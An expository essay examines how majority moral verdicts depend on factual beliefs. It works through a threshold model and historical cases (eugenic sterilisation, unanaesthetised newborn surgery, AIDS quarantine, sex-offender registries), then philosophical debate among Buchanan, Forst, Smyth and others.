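# Majority moral verdicts that rest on mistaken factual beliefs

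## How a moral verdict depends on facts

Many of the moral views that most people in a country hold depend on factual claims about how dangerous a practice is, whom it hurts, or what the people who engage in it are like. Some of those claims are false. Psychologists, political scientists and philosophers have all studied what happens to the moral view when the claim behind it is false. The same dependence on factual claims appears in ordinary quarrels.

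A father sends his daughter back to school two days after a fever. Another parent thinks he did wrong, because she believes the girl can still infect the class. A third parent thinks he did nothing wrong, because she believes a child is no longer contagious by then. Both think it is wrong to expose other people's children to illness to avoid missing a day of work. They disagree only about whether the girl is still contagious, which a paediatrician could probably settle without discussing ethics.

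### The parts of a verdict

A verdict here is a judgment that an act, policy or person is right, wrong, acceptable or blameworthy. Each parent reaches a verdict from two premises. The evaluative premise is a claim about what matters and how much. In this case, it is that sparing other children an illness matters more than a day's work. The factual premise is a claim, true or false, about how the world is, which the person offers as a reason for the verdict. In this case, it is that the girl is (or isn't) still contagious.

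Neither premise is enough for a verdict alone. "She is contagious" doesn't show that anyone did wrong unless we also assume that infecting others is bad. Philosophers usually trace this gap between "is" and "ought" to David Hume. The principle about other people's children also needs a fact about this child before it can be used to condemn anyone in particular. So a verdict can change because the value or the fact changed, and the two changes look the same from the outside.

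In one study, the moral verdicts of a group of American physicians changed with the facts of the case. *The Culture of Morality* (Turiel, 2002) describes how researchers gave nearly 200 physicians six stories about a doctor who considers deceiving an insurer to get a patient's care paid for. In every story, the insurer will otherwise refuse and the patient cannot afford to pay, but the medical condition varies. When the patient had a life-threatening condition and needed coronary bypass surgery, 58% judged that the doctor should deceive the insurer. The share was 56% for an arterial graft, 48% for pain medication and nutrition in incurable ovarian cancer, 35% for a mammogram for a woman with a family history of breast cancer, 32% for a psychiatric referral for depression, and 3% for cosmetic surgery on the nose.

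Presumably most of these physicians would have agreed, if asked in general terms, that dishonesty is wrong. Turiel thinks they weighed the patient's well-being against the wrong of deceiving, and were more willing to endorse deception when the stakes were higher. That seems right but incomplete. 42% did not endorse the deception even with a life at risk, and we can't tell why from the percentages. Some may have given honesty more weight, while others may have assumed an additional fact, such as that the insurer would find out.

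### Duncker, Asch and the witches

The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker published an early statement of the idea in 1939. He criticized ethical relativism, in particular the inference from societies' disagreements about right and wrong that nothing in morality is constant. He argued that one must first check whether the societies are judging the same thing.

Duncker's best-known example is usury. In biblical times, taking interest on a loan was a sin, and today hardly anyone objects to it. In a paper that Ragsdale quotes at length in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* (2003), Duncker argues that the early borrower was typically someone in desperate need, whereas the borrower under capitalism typically puts the money to productive use and can share the profit. The practice changed, so there are "two different meanings of money-lending each of which receives its specific valuation". Duncker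 proposed the general hypothesis that the relation between meaning and value is invariant, so people who value an act differently also understand it differently.

On Duncker's account, the ancient critic of usury was right about ancient loans, so nobody in this example is mistaken. Duncker's hypothesis therefore applies to many cases besides those involving false beliefs. It also implies that people today should judge interest on a loan for urgent medical care more as the ancients did, which could be tested.

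Solomon Asch, the social psychologist known for his conformity experiments, developed the argument in 1952. He took the essential claim of relativism to be that people can judge the same situation in opposite ways, and he doubted that they do. He thought relativists made the same error as moral absolutists, who hold that some acts are right or wrong whatever the circumstances. Both treat an act as having a fixed meaning apart from its context. In his alternative, "relational determination", the context determines what an act means to a person, and that meaning determines how the person values it.

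One difficulty is that "meaning" can stretch to fit anything. Ragsdale asked people to explain the values they had just ranked in a survey and found that the "equality" one person ranks first is very different from the "equality" another ranks last. They may have been judging different things, or people who care little for equality may describe it unflatteringly, in which case the value produced the meaning. Ragsdale's later restatement, *Relational Determination in Interpersonal and Intrapsychic Experience* (2021), makes a weaker claim, that differences in value need not be fundamental and may instead be factual differences in how people understand a situation. The idea of a factual premise is narrower and avoids some of this trouble, provided one can state the premise and check it without mentioning the verdict.

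C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, argued that all peoples share one moral law. When someone objected that the English had been putting witches to death three hundred years earlier, he replied that they stopped because they no longer believed witches existed. If people really did get powers from the devil and use them to kill their neighbours, he thought, surely everyone would agree that they deserved death. He allowed that disbelief in witches may be a great advance in knowledge, but he saw no moral advance in not executing them once you think there are none. He compared this to a man who sets no mousetraps because he believes there are no mice in the house.

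Lewis is right that the verdict on witches depended on a factual belief, but he is too quick to conclude that only the belief changed. His "surely" is open to doubt, because many people now reject the death penalty for any crime and would presumably want a real witch imprisoned instead. Tolerance for torture and public execution has declined considerably, as has belief in witches, so the end of the witch trials doesn't by itself show that the underlying values stayed the same.

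The evidence that all moral disagreement comes down to facts is poor. Tersman (2021), in the encyclopedia entry *Moral Disagreement*, grants that moral disputes often stem from disagreement about non-moral facts, as when people differ over the death penalty because they differ about its effects. Tersman calls a disagreement "radical" only if it would survive even in the best conditions human inquirers could hope for. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought he had found something close to this in 1954, when he studied the Hopi and reported differences from white Americans in basic moral attitudes that differences in non-moral belief could not explain. Other philosophers cite the "culture of honor" among white Americans in the South, which permits harsh responses to minor insults, because it is hard to name a factual disagreement between Southerners and Northerners that would explain it. Critics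 have contested both cases, and Tersman suggests that any confident estimate of how much disagreement is radical may be premature. This report relies only on the weaker claim that some moral verdicts depend on facts, and which ones do has to be found out case by case.

### A threshold for supporting a restriction

A small model makes the dependence exact. Suppose a public is considering a ban on some practice. Let *p* be the probability that the practice causes a certain harm, *B* the badness of that harm, and *C* the cost of the ban, in the same units as *B*. Someone who weighs only these things supports the ban when

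*p* × *B* > *C*

or, dividing both sides by *B*, when *p* > *C*/*B*. Take a badness of 100 and a cost of 10. The threshold is then 10/100, or 0.10. A public that believes the probability is 0.30 expects harm of 30, which exceeds 10, and supports the ban. If the true figure is 0.03, the expected harm is 3, and the same public with the same values would oppose it.

Here *B* and *C* express the evaluative premise and *p* the factual one. The verdict depends on which side of the threshold the believed value of *p* falls, so the size of the error matters less than one might expect. A public that believes *p* is 0.30 when it is 0.15 overestimates the risk by a factor of two but still reaches the verdict that the facts support. A public that believes *p* is 0.11 when it is 0.09 is nearly right but supports a ban it would otherwise oppose. People can also underestimate the risk, and those who believe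 *p* is 0.03 when it is 0.30 will tolerate something that, by their own values, they should restrict.

Nor does the true figure dictate one verdict for everybody. Someone who puts the badness at 1,000 has a threshold of 0.01 and will support the ban at 0.03 with no factual mistake at all. (This is also why it is difficult to read people's values off their verdicts: high fear and high concern can produce the same "yes".)

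The arithmetic assumes that the ban removes the harm completely. If it prevents only half, the benefit is half as large and the threshold rises to 0.20. *B* and *C* also depend on facts as well as values, since how much an outcome hurts people and how much a ban burdens them are partly factual questions.

The threshold model's larger omissions are moral. It leaves out rights. Locking up a thousand innocent people might prevent more harm than it causes, and most people would still call it wrong. The model also leaves out desert. Someone may hold that a murderer deserves a severe punishment whether or not it deters anyone, and Lewis's witches were to die because they were thought to deserve it. Finally, the model leaves out duties that do not depend on outcomes, such as a duty not to lie, which may have held back some of the physicians. Facts still matter to verdicts based on these considerations,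 since a person who did not commit the murder does not deserve the punishment. But these verdicts depend on different facts, so correcting an estimate of risk may not change them.

### False beliefs about risk, harm and other groups

The parents at the school gate disagreed about the risk that an act would lead to an outcome both would recognise as bad. In the threshold model, this is a mistake about *p*. Mistakes of this kind are the easiest to study because researchers can often count the cases.

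Beliefs about whether an outcome hurts anyone, and how much, are harder to pin down, partly because people don't simply accept what a researcher tells them. Psychologists have long used a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have sex in circumstances meant to rule out any harm. Many participants condemn the pair and then seem unable to say why, a state that researchers call moral dumbfounding. But *Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* reports three studies in which participants tended not to believe that the act was harmless. Once the researchers took account of those beliefs and of participants' own standards, their estimate of how many were truly dumbfounded fell to about zero. The participants' doubts may have been quite reasonable. A moral verdict therefore depends on the facts as the person believes them, which may differ from the facts stated in the questionnaire.

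Moral verdicts also depend on beliefs about what members of other groups do, what they want and how dangerous they are. Such a belief can enter the model as an inflated *p* for everyone in the group. It can also work outside the model, by making people think that the group deserves what happens to it. *Problems with Ethical Relativism*, a textbook chapter, takes this furthest, arguing that even the dispute with Nazism is not over fundamental values, since the Nazis too distinguished justified from unjustified homicide. That seems too generous to the Nazis, because people who hate a group have a motive to believe bad things about it, and the hatred may well outlast the belief. Duncker recognised this problem in a footnote that Walter quotes, where he discussed a rationalisation that ends in intellectual dishonesty, which he described as a mixture of willed and unwilled blindness.

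### What counts as a majority, and as false

A majority verdict here is the answer that more than half of a specified population gives to a specified question at a specified time. These details matter because Americans in 1990 and Americans now are different populations, and "Is it wrong?" and "Should it be illegal?" are different questions. If 45% condemn a practice, 35% accept it and 20% have no view, condemnation is the most common answer but not a majority verdict.

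People in a majority can also have different reasons for their view. Suppose 60% of a public supports a ban, and 25 of those 60 points come from people who would drop their support if they learned the true risk. Correcting the belief would reduce support to 35%, so the majority rests on the mistake. If only 8 points came from such people, support would fall to 52% and the ban would still have a majority. A false belief can therefore be very common among a policy's supporters without the majority depending on it.

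The belief can be called false only if the claim is definite enough to check and the evidence is good enough that the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect the verdict. Expert disapproval alone is not enough. In the example above, if careful studies put the probability between 0.02 and 0.05, a public that believes 0.30 is wrong in a way that matters to the verdict, because the whole range lies below 0.10. If the studies range from 0.03 to 0.20, the evidence falls on both sides of the threshold, and it is fairer to call the matter "disputed". The deterrent effect of the death penalty is disputed in this sense. People who hold a false belief aren't necessarily foolish, since they may have had good reason to trust whoever told them.

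Some claims look factual but cannot be checked. In *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, Rachels (1999) imagines a society that refuses to eat cows because its members believe that human souls come to inhabit them. They may value human life exactly as their beef-eating neighbours do, but no agreed test could show either side to be wrong. Ragsdale similarly treats the abortion question as depending on whether people believe the fetus is fully human. That belief is only partly about facts. A doctor can measure when a heartbeat starts, but "fully human" includes a judgment about whose life counts, so calling either side's answer a factual error would presuppose a moral position.

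### Where a language model's verdict can differ

This matters for language models, which are AI systems that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer questions and follow instructions. The training text contains many condemnations of particular practices. It also contains the accident statistics, medical trials and crime figures that undercut some of those condemnations, which most people who condemn the practices have never read. A model that has learned both may give the public's verdict because that verdict is so common in the text. Or it may combine the public's values with the more accurate figure, 0.03 where the public believes 0.30, and oppose a ban that most people support. But a model that gave less weight to the harm would also oppose the ban, so disagreement with the majority doesn't by itself show whether the model has different information or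 different values.

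## Majority verdicts that rested on false beliefs

Four cases, all mainly American, are old enough for researchers to have settled the facts. In each, most people in some population accepted a harsh practice that a factual belief seemed to justify, and later research showed that the belief was false. The verdict did not always change as a result.

### Eugenic sterilisation

Eugenics aimed to improve a population's heredity by controlling who has children. Thirty-two American states passed eugenic sterilisation laws between 1907 and 1937, and Stern (2021) estimates that about 60,000 people were sterilised under state laws up to the 1970s. California had by far the largest programme. In *States of Eugenics*, Wellerstein counts over 20,000 operations there, nearly as many as in the next four states combined.

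In a 1937 poll by *Fortune* magazine, about two-thirds of respondents supported sterilising "mental defectives", 63% supported sterilising criminals, and only 15% opposed both.

The main factual premise was that "feeble-mindedness", a loose label for low intelligence, passes from parent to child and causes crime and poverty. The psychologist Henry Goddard supplied much of the supposed evidence. Duggan (1915) reviewed Goddard's book *Feeble-Mindedness; Its Cause and Consequences* under the same title, and told doctors that half of all paupers, habitual drunkards and prostitutes were feeble-minded, along with a quarter to a half of prisoners. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*. The opinion, which the *Journal of Heredity* later reprinted with the biologist Paul Popenoe's article *The Progress of Eugenical Sterilization*, describes Carrie Buck as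 feeble-minded, the daughter of a feeble-minded mother and the mother of an "illegitimate feeble minded child". The legal historian Paul Lombardo later found school records showing that Buck had done normal schoolwork and that her daughter had made the honour roll.

Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *A historical perspective on eugenics* now calls it "scientifically untenable" that single-gene disorders drive most mental illness, intellectual disability, criminality and social deviance. The laboratory's site once housed the Eugenics Record Office, which promoted that idea. The case for sterilisation also assumed that the operations would make the targeted conditions much rarer, which was false even if the eugenicists were right about genetics.

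Suppose that a single recessive gene causes feeble-mindedness, so that a child is affected only after inheriting a copy from each parent. Let *q* be the proportion of all copies of the gene that are the harmful version. If people mate at random, *q*² of them are affected, so a rate of 1 in 100 means that *q* is 0.1. Any given harmful copy has a 0.9 chance of being in someone who carries only one and is therefore healthy. An affected child needs two such copies, so 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of affected children have two healthy parents. If the state sterilised every affected person in every generation, then after *n* generations the proportion of harmful copies would be

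*q* / (1 + *nq*)

It would take about 22 generations for the share of affected people to fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and about 306 for it to fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917 and put the longer wait at more than 8,000 years.

Asylum doctors could reach the same conclusion without algebra. *Defective data*, a history of the British debate, describes a 1930 report by Frank Gill, the superintendent of a Lancashire institution. Gill did not object to sterilisation as such, but he noted that very few parents of the 2,500 inmates at one institution were themselves certifiable, and that "no sterilisation laws could touch" the rest.

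Both premises were therefore in doubt before the American programmes reached their height, but the programmes continued. *Eugenics and Involuntary Sterilization* (2015) reports that in the late 1930s proponents began to justify the operations as protecting vulnerable women from unwanted pregnancy. The programmes declined rapidly after the news of Nazi eugenics, under which German courts had approved at least 400,000 sterilisations. Virginia still kept its law until 1974, and in the 1970s women of Mexican origin sued over unwanted sterilisations at a public hospital in Los Angeles. By then, the arguments for sterilisation were more about public money than genes.

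A practice that outlasts its main justification probably had other support. *Eugenia, esterilização e memória histórica nos EUA* draws on 19,000 sterilisation recommendations from California and reports ethnic and gender bias in who was chosen. In a book on the Buck case, Cohen finds a pronounced class bias. Men made up about 53% of those legally sterilised up to the end of 1927, but women made up 67% of the institutionalised people sterilised over the next five years, and poor women were the most common victims. Contempt for poor and disabled people and the wish to save money helped to sustain the policy, though some voters no doubt believed the science and meant well.

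Not everyone who accepted the heredity premise accepted the verdict. *The Sterilisation of the Unfit* (1913), an unsigned medical article, agreed that feeble-mindedness was hereditary and that such conditions should not be passed on. It still called sterilisation a "most drastic" remedy, because it would take away a natural right to have children. Someone who gave that right enough weight could have been right about the policy even if all their beliefs about the genetics were mistaken.

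### Surgery on newborns with little or no anaesthetic

For much of the twentieth century, surgeons operated on newborns who had received a drug to paralyse them and little or nothing for pain. The majority in this case was among doctors, since parents often did not know. Kanwaljeet Anand and Albert Aynsley-Green reviewed the reports published from 1954 to 1983 on one common operation, which closes a blood vessel near the heart that normally shuts after birth. In 77% of cases, the babies received only a muscle relaxant, or a relaxant with intermittent nitrous oxide.

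Doctors gave several reasons for withholding anaesthetic from newborns. They thought a newborn's nervous system was too immature to register pain, partly because many of its nerves lack myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up signals. They also thought the baby would not remember any pain it did feel. And they feared that anaesthetic drugs would kill a small, sick infant, which had some basis given the drugs and monitoring of earlier decades.

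In 1987 Anand, Aynsley-Green and Wolfgang Sippell published a randomised trial in *The Lancet*. Sixteen premature babies had the heart-vessel operation with nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and half also received fentanyl, a strong opioid. The babies without fentanyl had much larger surges of stress hormones and more circulatory and metabolic complications afterwards. Later that year, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Anand and Paul Hickey answered the argument that babies can't feel pain because their nerves lack myelin. They pointed out that adults also feel pain through nerve fibres with little or no myelin, and that even if a baby's signals travel more slowly, they cover a shorter distance.

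The trial indicated that babies did better with the drug, which undercut the safety argument against using it. Without that argument, even a moderate chance that a baby was suffering was reason enough to give the drug. A sceptic could still have doubted that the babies consciously felt pain, since a hormone surge doesn't prove it, but that doubt made little practical difference.

Practice changed within a few years. Publicity helped, especially about Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby who had heart surgery in Washington in 1985 with only a paralysing drug. His mother learned after his death that he had been given no anaesthetic. In 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics stated that doctors should not withhold anaesthesia from newborns solely because of their age.

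This is the clearest of the four cases. The same doctors gave anaesthetics to older children, so they plainly thought it was wrong to operate on a child who would feel the pain, and few of them had any reason to despise babies or stood to gain from their suffering. But a British survey published in 1988 found that most paediatric anaesthetists already believed newborns felt pain, though few routinely prescribed opioids for them after major surgery. Those doctors withheld opioids because they feared the drugs, and perhaps out of habit, rather than because they thought newborns felt no pain.

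### Isolating people with AIDS

In December 1985 a *Los Angeles Times* poll found that 51% of Americans supported quarantining people with AIDS, 48% would approve identity cards for people who tested positive for antibodies to the virus, and 15% would tattoo those who had the disease.

Many in the same public thought AIDS spread through everyday contact. In a *New York Times*/CBS News poll that September, close to half believed people could catch it from a shared drinking glass, and more than a quarter from a toilet seat. This worry had not been unreasonable in 1983, when doctors did not yet know how the disease spread and a few had speculated in print about household transmission. But by early 1986 there was direct evidence against it. Gerald Friedland and colleagues tested 101 people who had lived with AIDS patients for at least three months, sharing kitchens, bathrooms and often cups.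 Only one was infected, a small child who had almost certainly acquired the virus from the mother around birth.

Support for quarantine then fell, but probably not because the public learned the facts. Gregory Herek, John Capitanio and Keith Widaman surveyed national samples about AIDS in 1991, 1997 and 1999. Over that period, support for quarantine dropped from about a third to about one in eight, while mistaken beliefs about casual contact became more common. In 1999, about half the public still thought a shared glass could transmit the virus.

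So support for quarantine fell even though the false belief did not weaken. Perhaps people had grown used to an epidemic that had not spread in the way they feared, or better treatment had made the disease less frightening. Quarantine may also have seemed less acceptable once people considered that it would have to last for life, as the infection does. Californians had to consider this in November 1986, when 71% voted against a ballot measure that would have opened the way to quarantine.

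Someone could also have supported isolation because of a true belief, that the virus spreads through sex and shared needles. Many Americans disapproved of the gay men and drug users who made up most early patients, and disapproving of a group can make it seem more dangerous. Herek and his colleagues found that the belief that people with AIDS deserve their illness also became more common in the 1990s. Support for isolation involved both error and contempt, and the error may have mattered less than it seemed to at the time.

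### Sex offenders and the "frightening and high" figure

Americans convicted of sex crimes often face rules that continue long after their sentences end, including public registries and bans on living near schools. In a 2005 Gallup poll, 94% of respondents favoured laws requiring people convicted of child molestation to register so that the public knows about them.

The usual reason is a belief that sex offenders nearly always offend again. The best-known source for this belief is a 2002 Supreme Court opinion, *McKune v. Lile*, in which Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote of a "frightening and high risk of recidivism" and cited an estimate of up to 80% for untreated offenders. The next year, in *Smith v. Doe*, the Court repeated the phrase while upholding Alaska's registry. In a 2015 law review article, Ira Ellman and Tara Ellman found that the Court had taken the 80% figure from a 1988 Justice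 Department handbook for people who treat imprisoned offenders. The handbook had taken it from a 1986 article in *Psychology Today*, a popular magazine, by two people who ran a treatment programme in an Oregon prison. The magazine article gave no data or reference for it.

Measured rates are far lower. The Bureau of Justice Statistics followed 9,691 male sex offenders released from prison in 15 states in 1994, and police arrested 5.3% of them for another sex crime within three years. In a later bureau study of prisoners released in 2005, 7.7% of the sex offenders were arrested again for rape or sexual assault within nine years. Arrest figures miss unreported crimes, and rates are higher over 15 or 20 years, exceeding 20% in some groups. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but none of this evidence supports a rate of 80% for sex offenders as a group.

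The fear has some basis, though. In the nine-year study, 7.7% of the released sex offenders were arrested for rape or sexual assault, compared with 2.3% of the other released prisoners. Someone who thinks the crime is terrible enough could know these rates and still want a registry, provided it prevents some of the crimes.

Jill Levenson and colleagues (2007) surveyed 193 residents of a Florida town, who estimated on average that about 75% of sex offenders reoffend. Seventy-three percent said they would support the community protection rules, wholly or in part, even without scientific evidence that the rules reduce sexual abuse. The sample was small and came from one place, and supporting rules without evidence that they work is a weaker commitment than supporting them despite evidence that they don't. Still, most of these respondents held a badly mistaken belief about risk and also said,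 in effect, that their support did not depend on evidence that the rules work.

The verdict has hardly changed. The registries remain, and the Supreme Court has not withdrawn the figure, although a federal appeals court cited doubts about it in 2016 when it stopped Michigan from applying new restrictions retroactively. The factual error is about as clear as in the case of the newborns, but here many people seem to want the rules anyway, out of anger at the crime or because they would rather take no chances with a child.

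### The claim that moral error is mostly factual error

Some philosophers have concluded from cases like these that moral error is usually factual error underneath. Richard Boyd, a defender of moral realism (the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them), wrote in 1988 that agreement on non-moral issues would remove almost all the moral disagreement found in ordinary life. Applied to a majority that got something wrong, the argument goes roughly like this:

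1. The majority relied on a factual premise that was false.
2. We can state that premise, and show that it is false, without first assuming that the verdict was wrong.
3. The majority's evaluative premise, joined to the true facts, would have given a better verdict.
4. People would in fact have changed their verdict if they had accepted the truth. In other words, the false claim was an *operative premise*, one whose correction changes the verdict of the person who holds it.
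5. So the mistake was in their facts, and their values were sound enough for the question at hand.

All four cases satisfy the first step. It is doubtful that eugenics satisfies the second, because officials diagnosed "feeble-mindedness" partly from conduct they disapproved of, such as having a child outside marriage. The argument depends most on the fourth step, which only the case of the newborns clearly satisfies. Also, anyone who looks for majorities with false beliefs will find them, so we can't infer from these four cases what share of all moral error comes from such beliefs.

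### Buchanan on how institutions spread false beliefs

The philosopher Allen Buchanan gives the most detailed account of why such errors become common and last so long. He starts from the fact that nobody can check most of what they believe. People learn from families, schools, churches and officials which facts to accept and whom to treat as an expert. Usually this serves them well, but Buchanan (2009) argues in *Philosophy and public policy* that it also makes their moral capacities easy to exploit. Someone with ordinary sympathy and a sense of duty will support something terrible if trusted sources convince them that it prevents a greater harm. Buchanan calls this the subversion of morality, and it doesn't require anybody to become more selfish or cruel.

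Buchanan calls the remedy social moral epistemology, the study of how institutions help or hinder people in forming the true beliefs they need for moral judgment. He developed the idea in several articles, including *Political liberalism and social epistemology* (2004), and used eugenics as the main example in *Institutions, beliefs and ethics* (2007). He argues that many eugenicists did think about individual rights but set them aside because of false claims by supposed experts. The usual view is that eugenicists cared about the common good and forgot those rights. The experts owed their standing to universities and medical journals. The institutions that should have caught the error employed the people who made it, so a layperson in 1925 who reasonably asked a doctor would often have heard the same error.

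False beliefs become even harder to correct once they belong to an ideology. Buchanan compares ideologies to immune systems because they include beliefs that neutralise criticism. If an ideology already explains why its critics are biased, its adherents won't consider their evidence. Buchanan (2021) also argues, in *When Knowing What Is Just and Being Committed to Achieving it*, that people can firmly grasp the correct principles of justice, want to realise them and have the power to do so, and still help to perpetuate injustice. They may think that society has already made most of the progress it needs, or that further progress is impossible.

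Buchanan (2025) holds in *Responsibility for Ideological Beliefs* that people can still be to blame for such beliefs. On this view, those who culpably create the environment that spreads the beliefs can also be to blame, and this may reduce or cancel the blame of the people they misled.

*Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics* (University at Buffalo, 2020), a page of philosophers' comments on Buchanan's eugenics article, includes a good objection from Stephen Kershnar. Buchanan's case depends on the claim that the eugenics debate would have gone better if people had paid attention to institutions, and Kershnar could not find an argument for that claim. Whoever decides which research deserves extra scrutiny may be as biased as the researchers. Buchanan would pick claims about race and intelligence, while an opponent might pick arguments for socialism.

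The case of the newborns suggests a partial reply, because a randomised trial, open publication and a mother who went to the press corrected that error without anyone having to decide in advance which opinions were dangerous. It is less clear whether the same methods would have stopped eugenics, since Punnett and Gill both published their doubts and the operations went on.

Kershnar thinks the moral problem with coercive eugenics is the coercion. Yet he defends sterilising people with severe cognitive disabilities because, he says, they cannot consent to pregnancy or look after a child. He considers it irrelevant whether Carrie Buck was actually disabled. Another commenter disagrees, citing bodily integrity and less restrictive alternatives. They do not seem to be arguing about whether feeble-mindedness runs in families, so correcting the eugenicists' genetics would not resolve their moral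 disagreement.

### Forst on missing injustice

In *Knowing What Justice Means and Being Committed to It*, a reply to the 2021 article, Rainer Forst doubts that anyone could have the firm grasp of justice that Buchanan describes while being so wrong about the society around them. On his view, understanding justice partly means being able to recognise injustice, so someone who can recite the principle of equal treatment but sees no serious racial injustice in the United States has a superficial grasp of the principle, rather than sound values and bad information. Forst suspects that such people misunderstand the principle itself. They may think, for instance, that justice is complete once everyone formally has certain rights, whether or not they can use them.

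He makes a similar point about pessimists. Someone who thinks humans are too selfish for equality probably has a different conception of justice, in which equality was never the aim, and isn't an egalitarian who is pessimistic about human nature.

I̶n̶ reply, Buchanan could say that it depends on how visible the injustice is.

A surgeon in 1975 who thought that newborns felt nothing did not have a superficial grasp of why cruelty is wrong. The surgeon recognised cruelty elsewhere, but here the paralysing drug kept the baby still and hid the evidence of pain. Forst's argument is much more convincing where victims have complained in public for decades, because ignoring them takes some effort. He assumes this himself, since he is discussing injustice that is obvious to anyone who does not share the delusion. A factual error can leave someone's values intact, but this becomes less likely the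 longer the error persists when it could easily be corrected.

### Smyth on non-moral ignorance

In *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, Nicholas Smyth (2019) argues more directly against moral realists who explain away history's slave-owners and persecutors by saying they had their facts wrong. He thinks this explanation almost always fails, for two main reasons.

Many of the supposed factual beliefs behind these verdicts are actually moral judgments. Realists often say that bigots shared our belief in human equality but falsely thought that some group was less than human. Smyth quotes Peter the Venerable, a twelfth-century French abbot, who told Jews he doubted whether a Jew could be really human. Peter was addressing them in words, so he can hardly have thought they were unable to reason. He objected that they denied the divinity of Christ, which they did. He used "human" to describe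 moral standing, so learning more biology would not have changed his mind.

The other reason is that people often cite a fact after they have reached the verdict. Smyth's example is someone who says that cockroaches are awful and we ought to exterminate them because they spread disease. The argument is valid if we add the premise that we ought to exterminate whatever spreads disease. But the speaker is probably just disgusted, and would go on hating cockroaches after learning that they are harmless. Smyth concludes that the false factual reasons historical figures gave for their moral views are only very weak evidence that those factual beliefs explain the views.

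He also makes a rough calculation, assuming that intuition explains 75% of moral beliefs and factual beliefs explain the other 25%. For two people who disagree, the chance that intuition explains both views is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. The chance that factual beliefs explain both is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, so ignorance of the facts would definitively account for only about 6% of disagreements.

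The 75% is an assumption, which Smyth considers conservative in light of Jonathan Haidt's work on moral intuition. The calculation also treats the two people's beliefs as independent, which they won't be if both grew up in the same culture. The two figures add up to only 62%. In the remaining 38% of disagreements, one person's view depends on facts and the other's doesn't. Smyth sets these cases aside in a footnote, but they matter for majority verdicts because a majority can disappear when only some of its members change their minds.

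A better reply to Smyth is that an intuition can outlast the false belief that caused it. A child who hears for years that a certain group carries disease may grow up disgusted by that group and remain disgusted after learning that the claim is false. That person's view no longer depends on the false belief, so correcting the belief now will achieve little, though it may still explain why the majority holds the view. This reply preserves the historical claim but weakens the practical one, since it implies that correcting some factual errors only works if it happens early.

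Smyth's question is also more demanding than the one about majorities. He asks what entitles us to trust our core moral convictions when whole societies have rejected them. One can think he is right about slavery and still think that mistaken beliefs about pain explain how doctors treated newborns.

### Brandt's Hopi and the culture of honour

If factual error explained nearly all moral disagreement, people who agreed on the facts would rarely disagree about morality. Brandt's fieldwork among the Hopi is the classic attempt to find people who agree on the facts but still disagree morally. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. Many white Americans would have objected, but one informant said of the Hopi, "Nobody objects to this."

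Doris and Stich (2012) recount in *As a Matter of Fact* that Brandt looked for a difference in belief that might explain the disagreement. The Hopi he spoke to did not think that animals cannot feel pain or that animals are rewarded in an afterlife. If anything, they saw animals as closer to humans than white Americans did. Brandt concluded that there was a "basic difference of attitude", but warned that this kind of fieldwork could not make anyone certain.

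Doris and Stich add evidence from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who studied the culture of honour among white Southerners. In one experiment, employers across the United States received a letter from an invented job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and then challenged him to a fight. In the other he had stolen a car because his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, those from Southern employers were significantly more sympathetic to the killer than those from Northern employers who had read the same account, while replies about the theft showed no regional difference.

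John Doris and Alexandra Plakias turned such cases into a general test in 2008. A realist must give what they call a "defusing explanation" of a moral disagreement, tracing it to ignorance, bias, irrationality or some other fault in how people formed their views. If no such explanation holds up, the disagreement is probably fundamental. Besides the culture of honour, they discuss a study in which Chinese participants were less harsh than American participants in judging an official who convicts an innocent man to prevent a riot. They don't claim that all moral disagreement is fundamental, but a few well-documented examples are enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who says that better information would remove almost all of it.

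The usual answer is that the two sides may not agree on the facts as much as they seem to. Brandt's informants said that birds feel pain, but they may not have pictured it vividly, and Brandt thought that people judge well only when they are vividly aware of the facts. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams questions whether an outsider could ever establish that two cultures understand an act in the same way, a doubt that Duncker would have shared. Such doubts are reasonable when the evidence is a few interviews. But if they are extended to all possible evidence, nothing could count against the factual explanation, and it would become uninformative.

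Nisbett and Cohen trace the South's culture of honour to the herders who settled much of the region. Herds are easy to steal, and where the law is far away, a man who lets an insult pass looks weak and may lose his animals. On this account, the code once depended on a belief about risk that was probably true. Most of the herds are now gone and there are police, so a Southerner today could learn that nobody will rob him for ignoring an insult. Doris and Stich think he might well keep the code anyway and say that honour is worth some violence. If so, the disagreement now rests on a difference in values, though it began with a difference in facts.

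## When a stated fact supports a verdict and when it only defends it

A Southerner who would keep the code of honour even without the risk of robbery isn't relying on that risk, even if he says he is. Smyth suspected the same of people who say they want cockroaches exterminated because they spread disease. Many surgeons, by contrast, started giving newborns anaesthetic once they accepted that it was safer for the babies. But until someone corrected the surgeons' beliefs, an observer would have had trouble telling them apart from the Southerner, because all of these people gave a factual reason for their verdict.

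### The counterfactual test

A factual premise is operative if the person would change their verdict on coming to believe the premise was false. If they would keep the verdict anyway, the premise is a *rationalisation*, which they cite to defend a verdict that doesn't depend on it.

Suppose two voters support a ban on a practice, and both give as their reason their belief that it has a 30% chance of causing serious harm. They then learn, and accept, that the chance is 3%. One drops her support, while the other keeps his and says the practice is degrading anyway. The danger was an operative premise for her and a rationalisation for him. He needn't have been lying, since he believed the figure and probably also believed it was why he supported the ban.

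The result of the test depends on what the person comes to believe instead. In the threshold model, a voter whose threshold is 0.10 will still support the ban after learning that the probability is 0.15 rather than 0.30. The risk was not just an excuse, because she would change her mind if she believed the probability was 0.03. A researcher who corrects beliefs by too little will mistake many real reasons for rationalisations.

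People also have more than one reason for most things. Suppose a man opposes a nuclear power station because he thinks that it will leak and that it will cost too much, and either reason would be enough for him. Correcting only one of these beliefs wouldn't change his mind, so each premise fails the test on its own. Yet he would support the power station if he learned that both were false, so the remedy is to correct the two beliefs together. He is different from someone who produces a new reason each time an old one fails, though it may take several rounds of correction to tell them apart.

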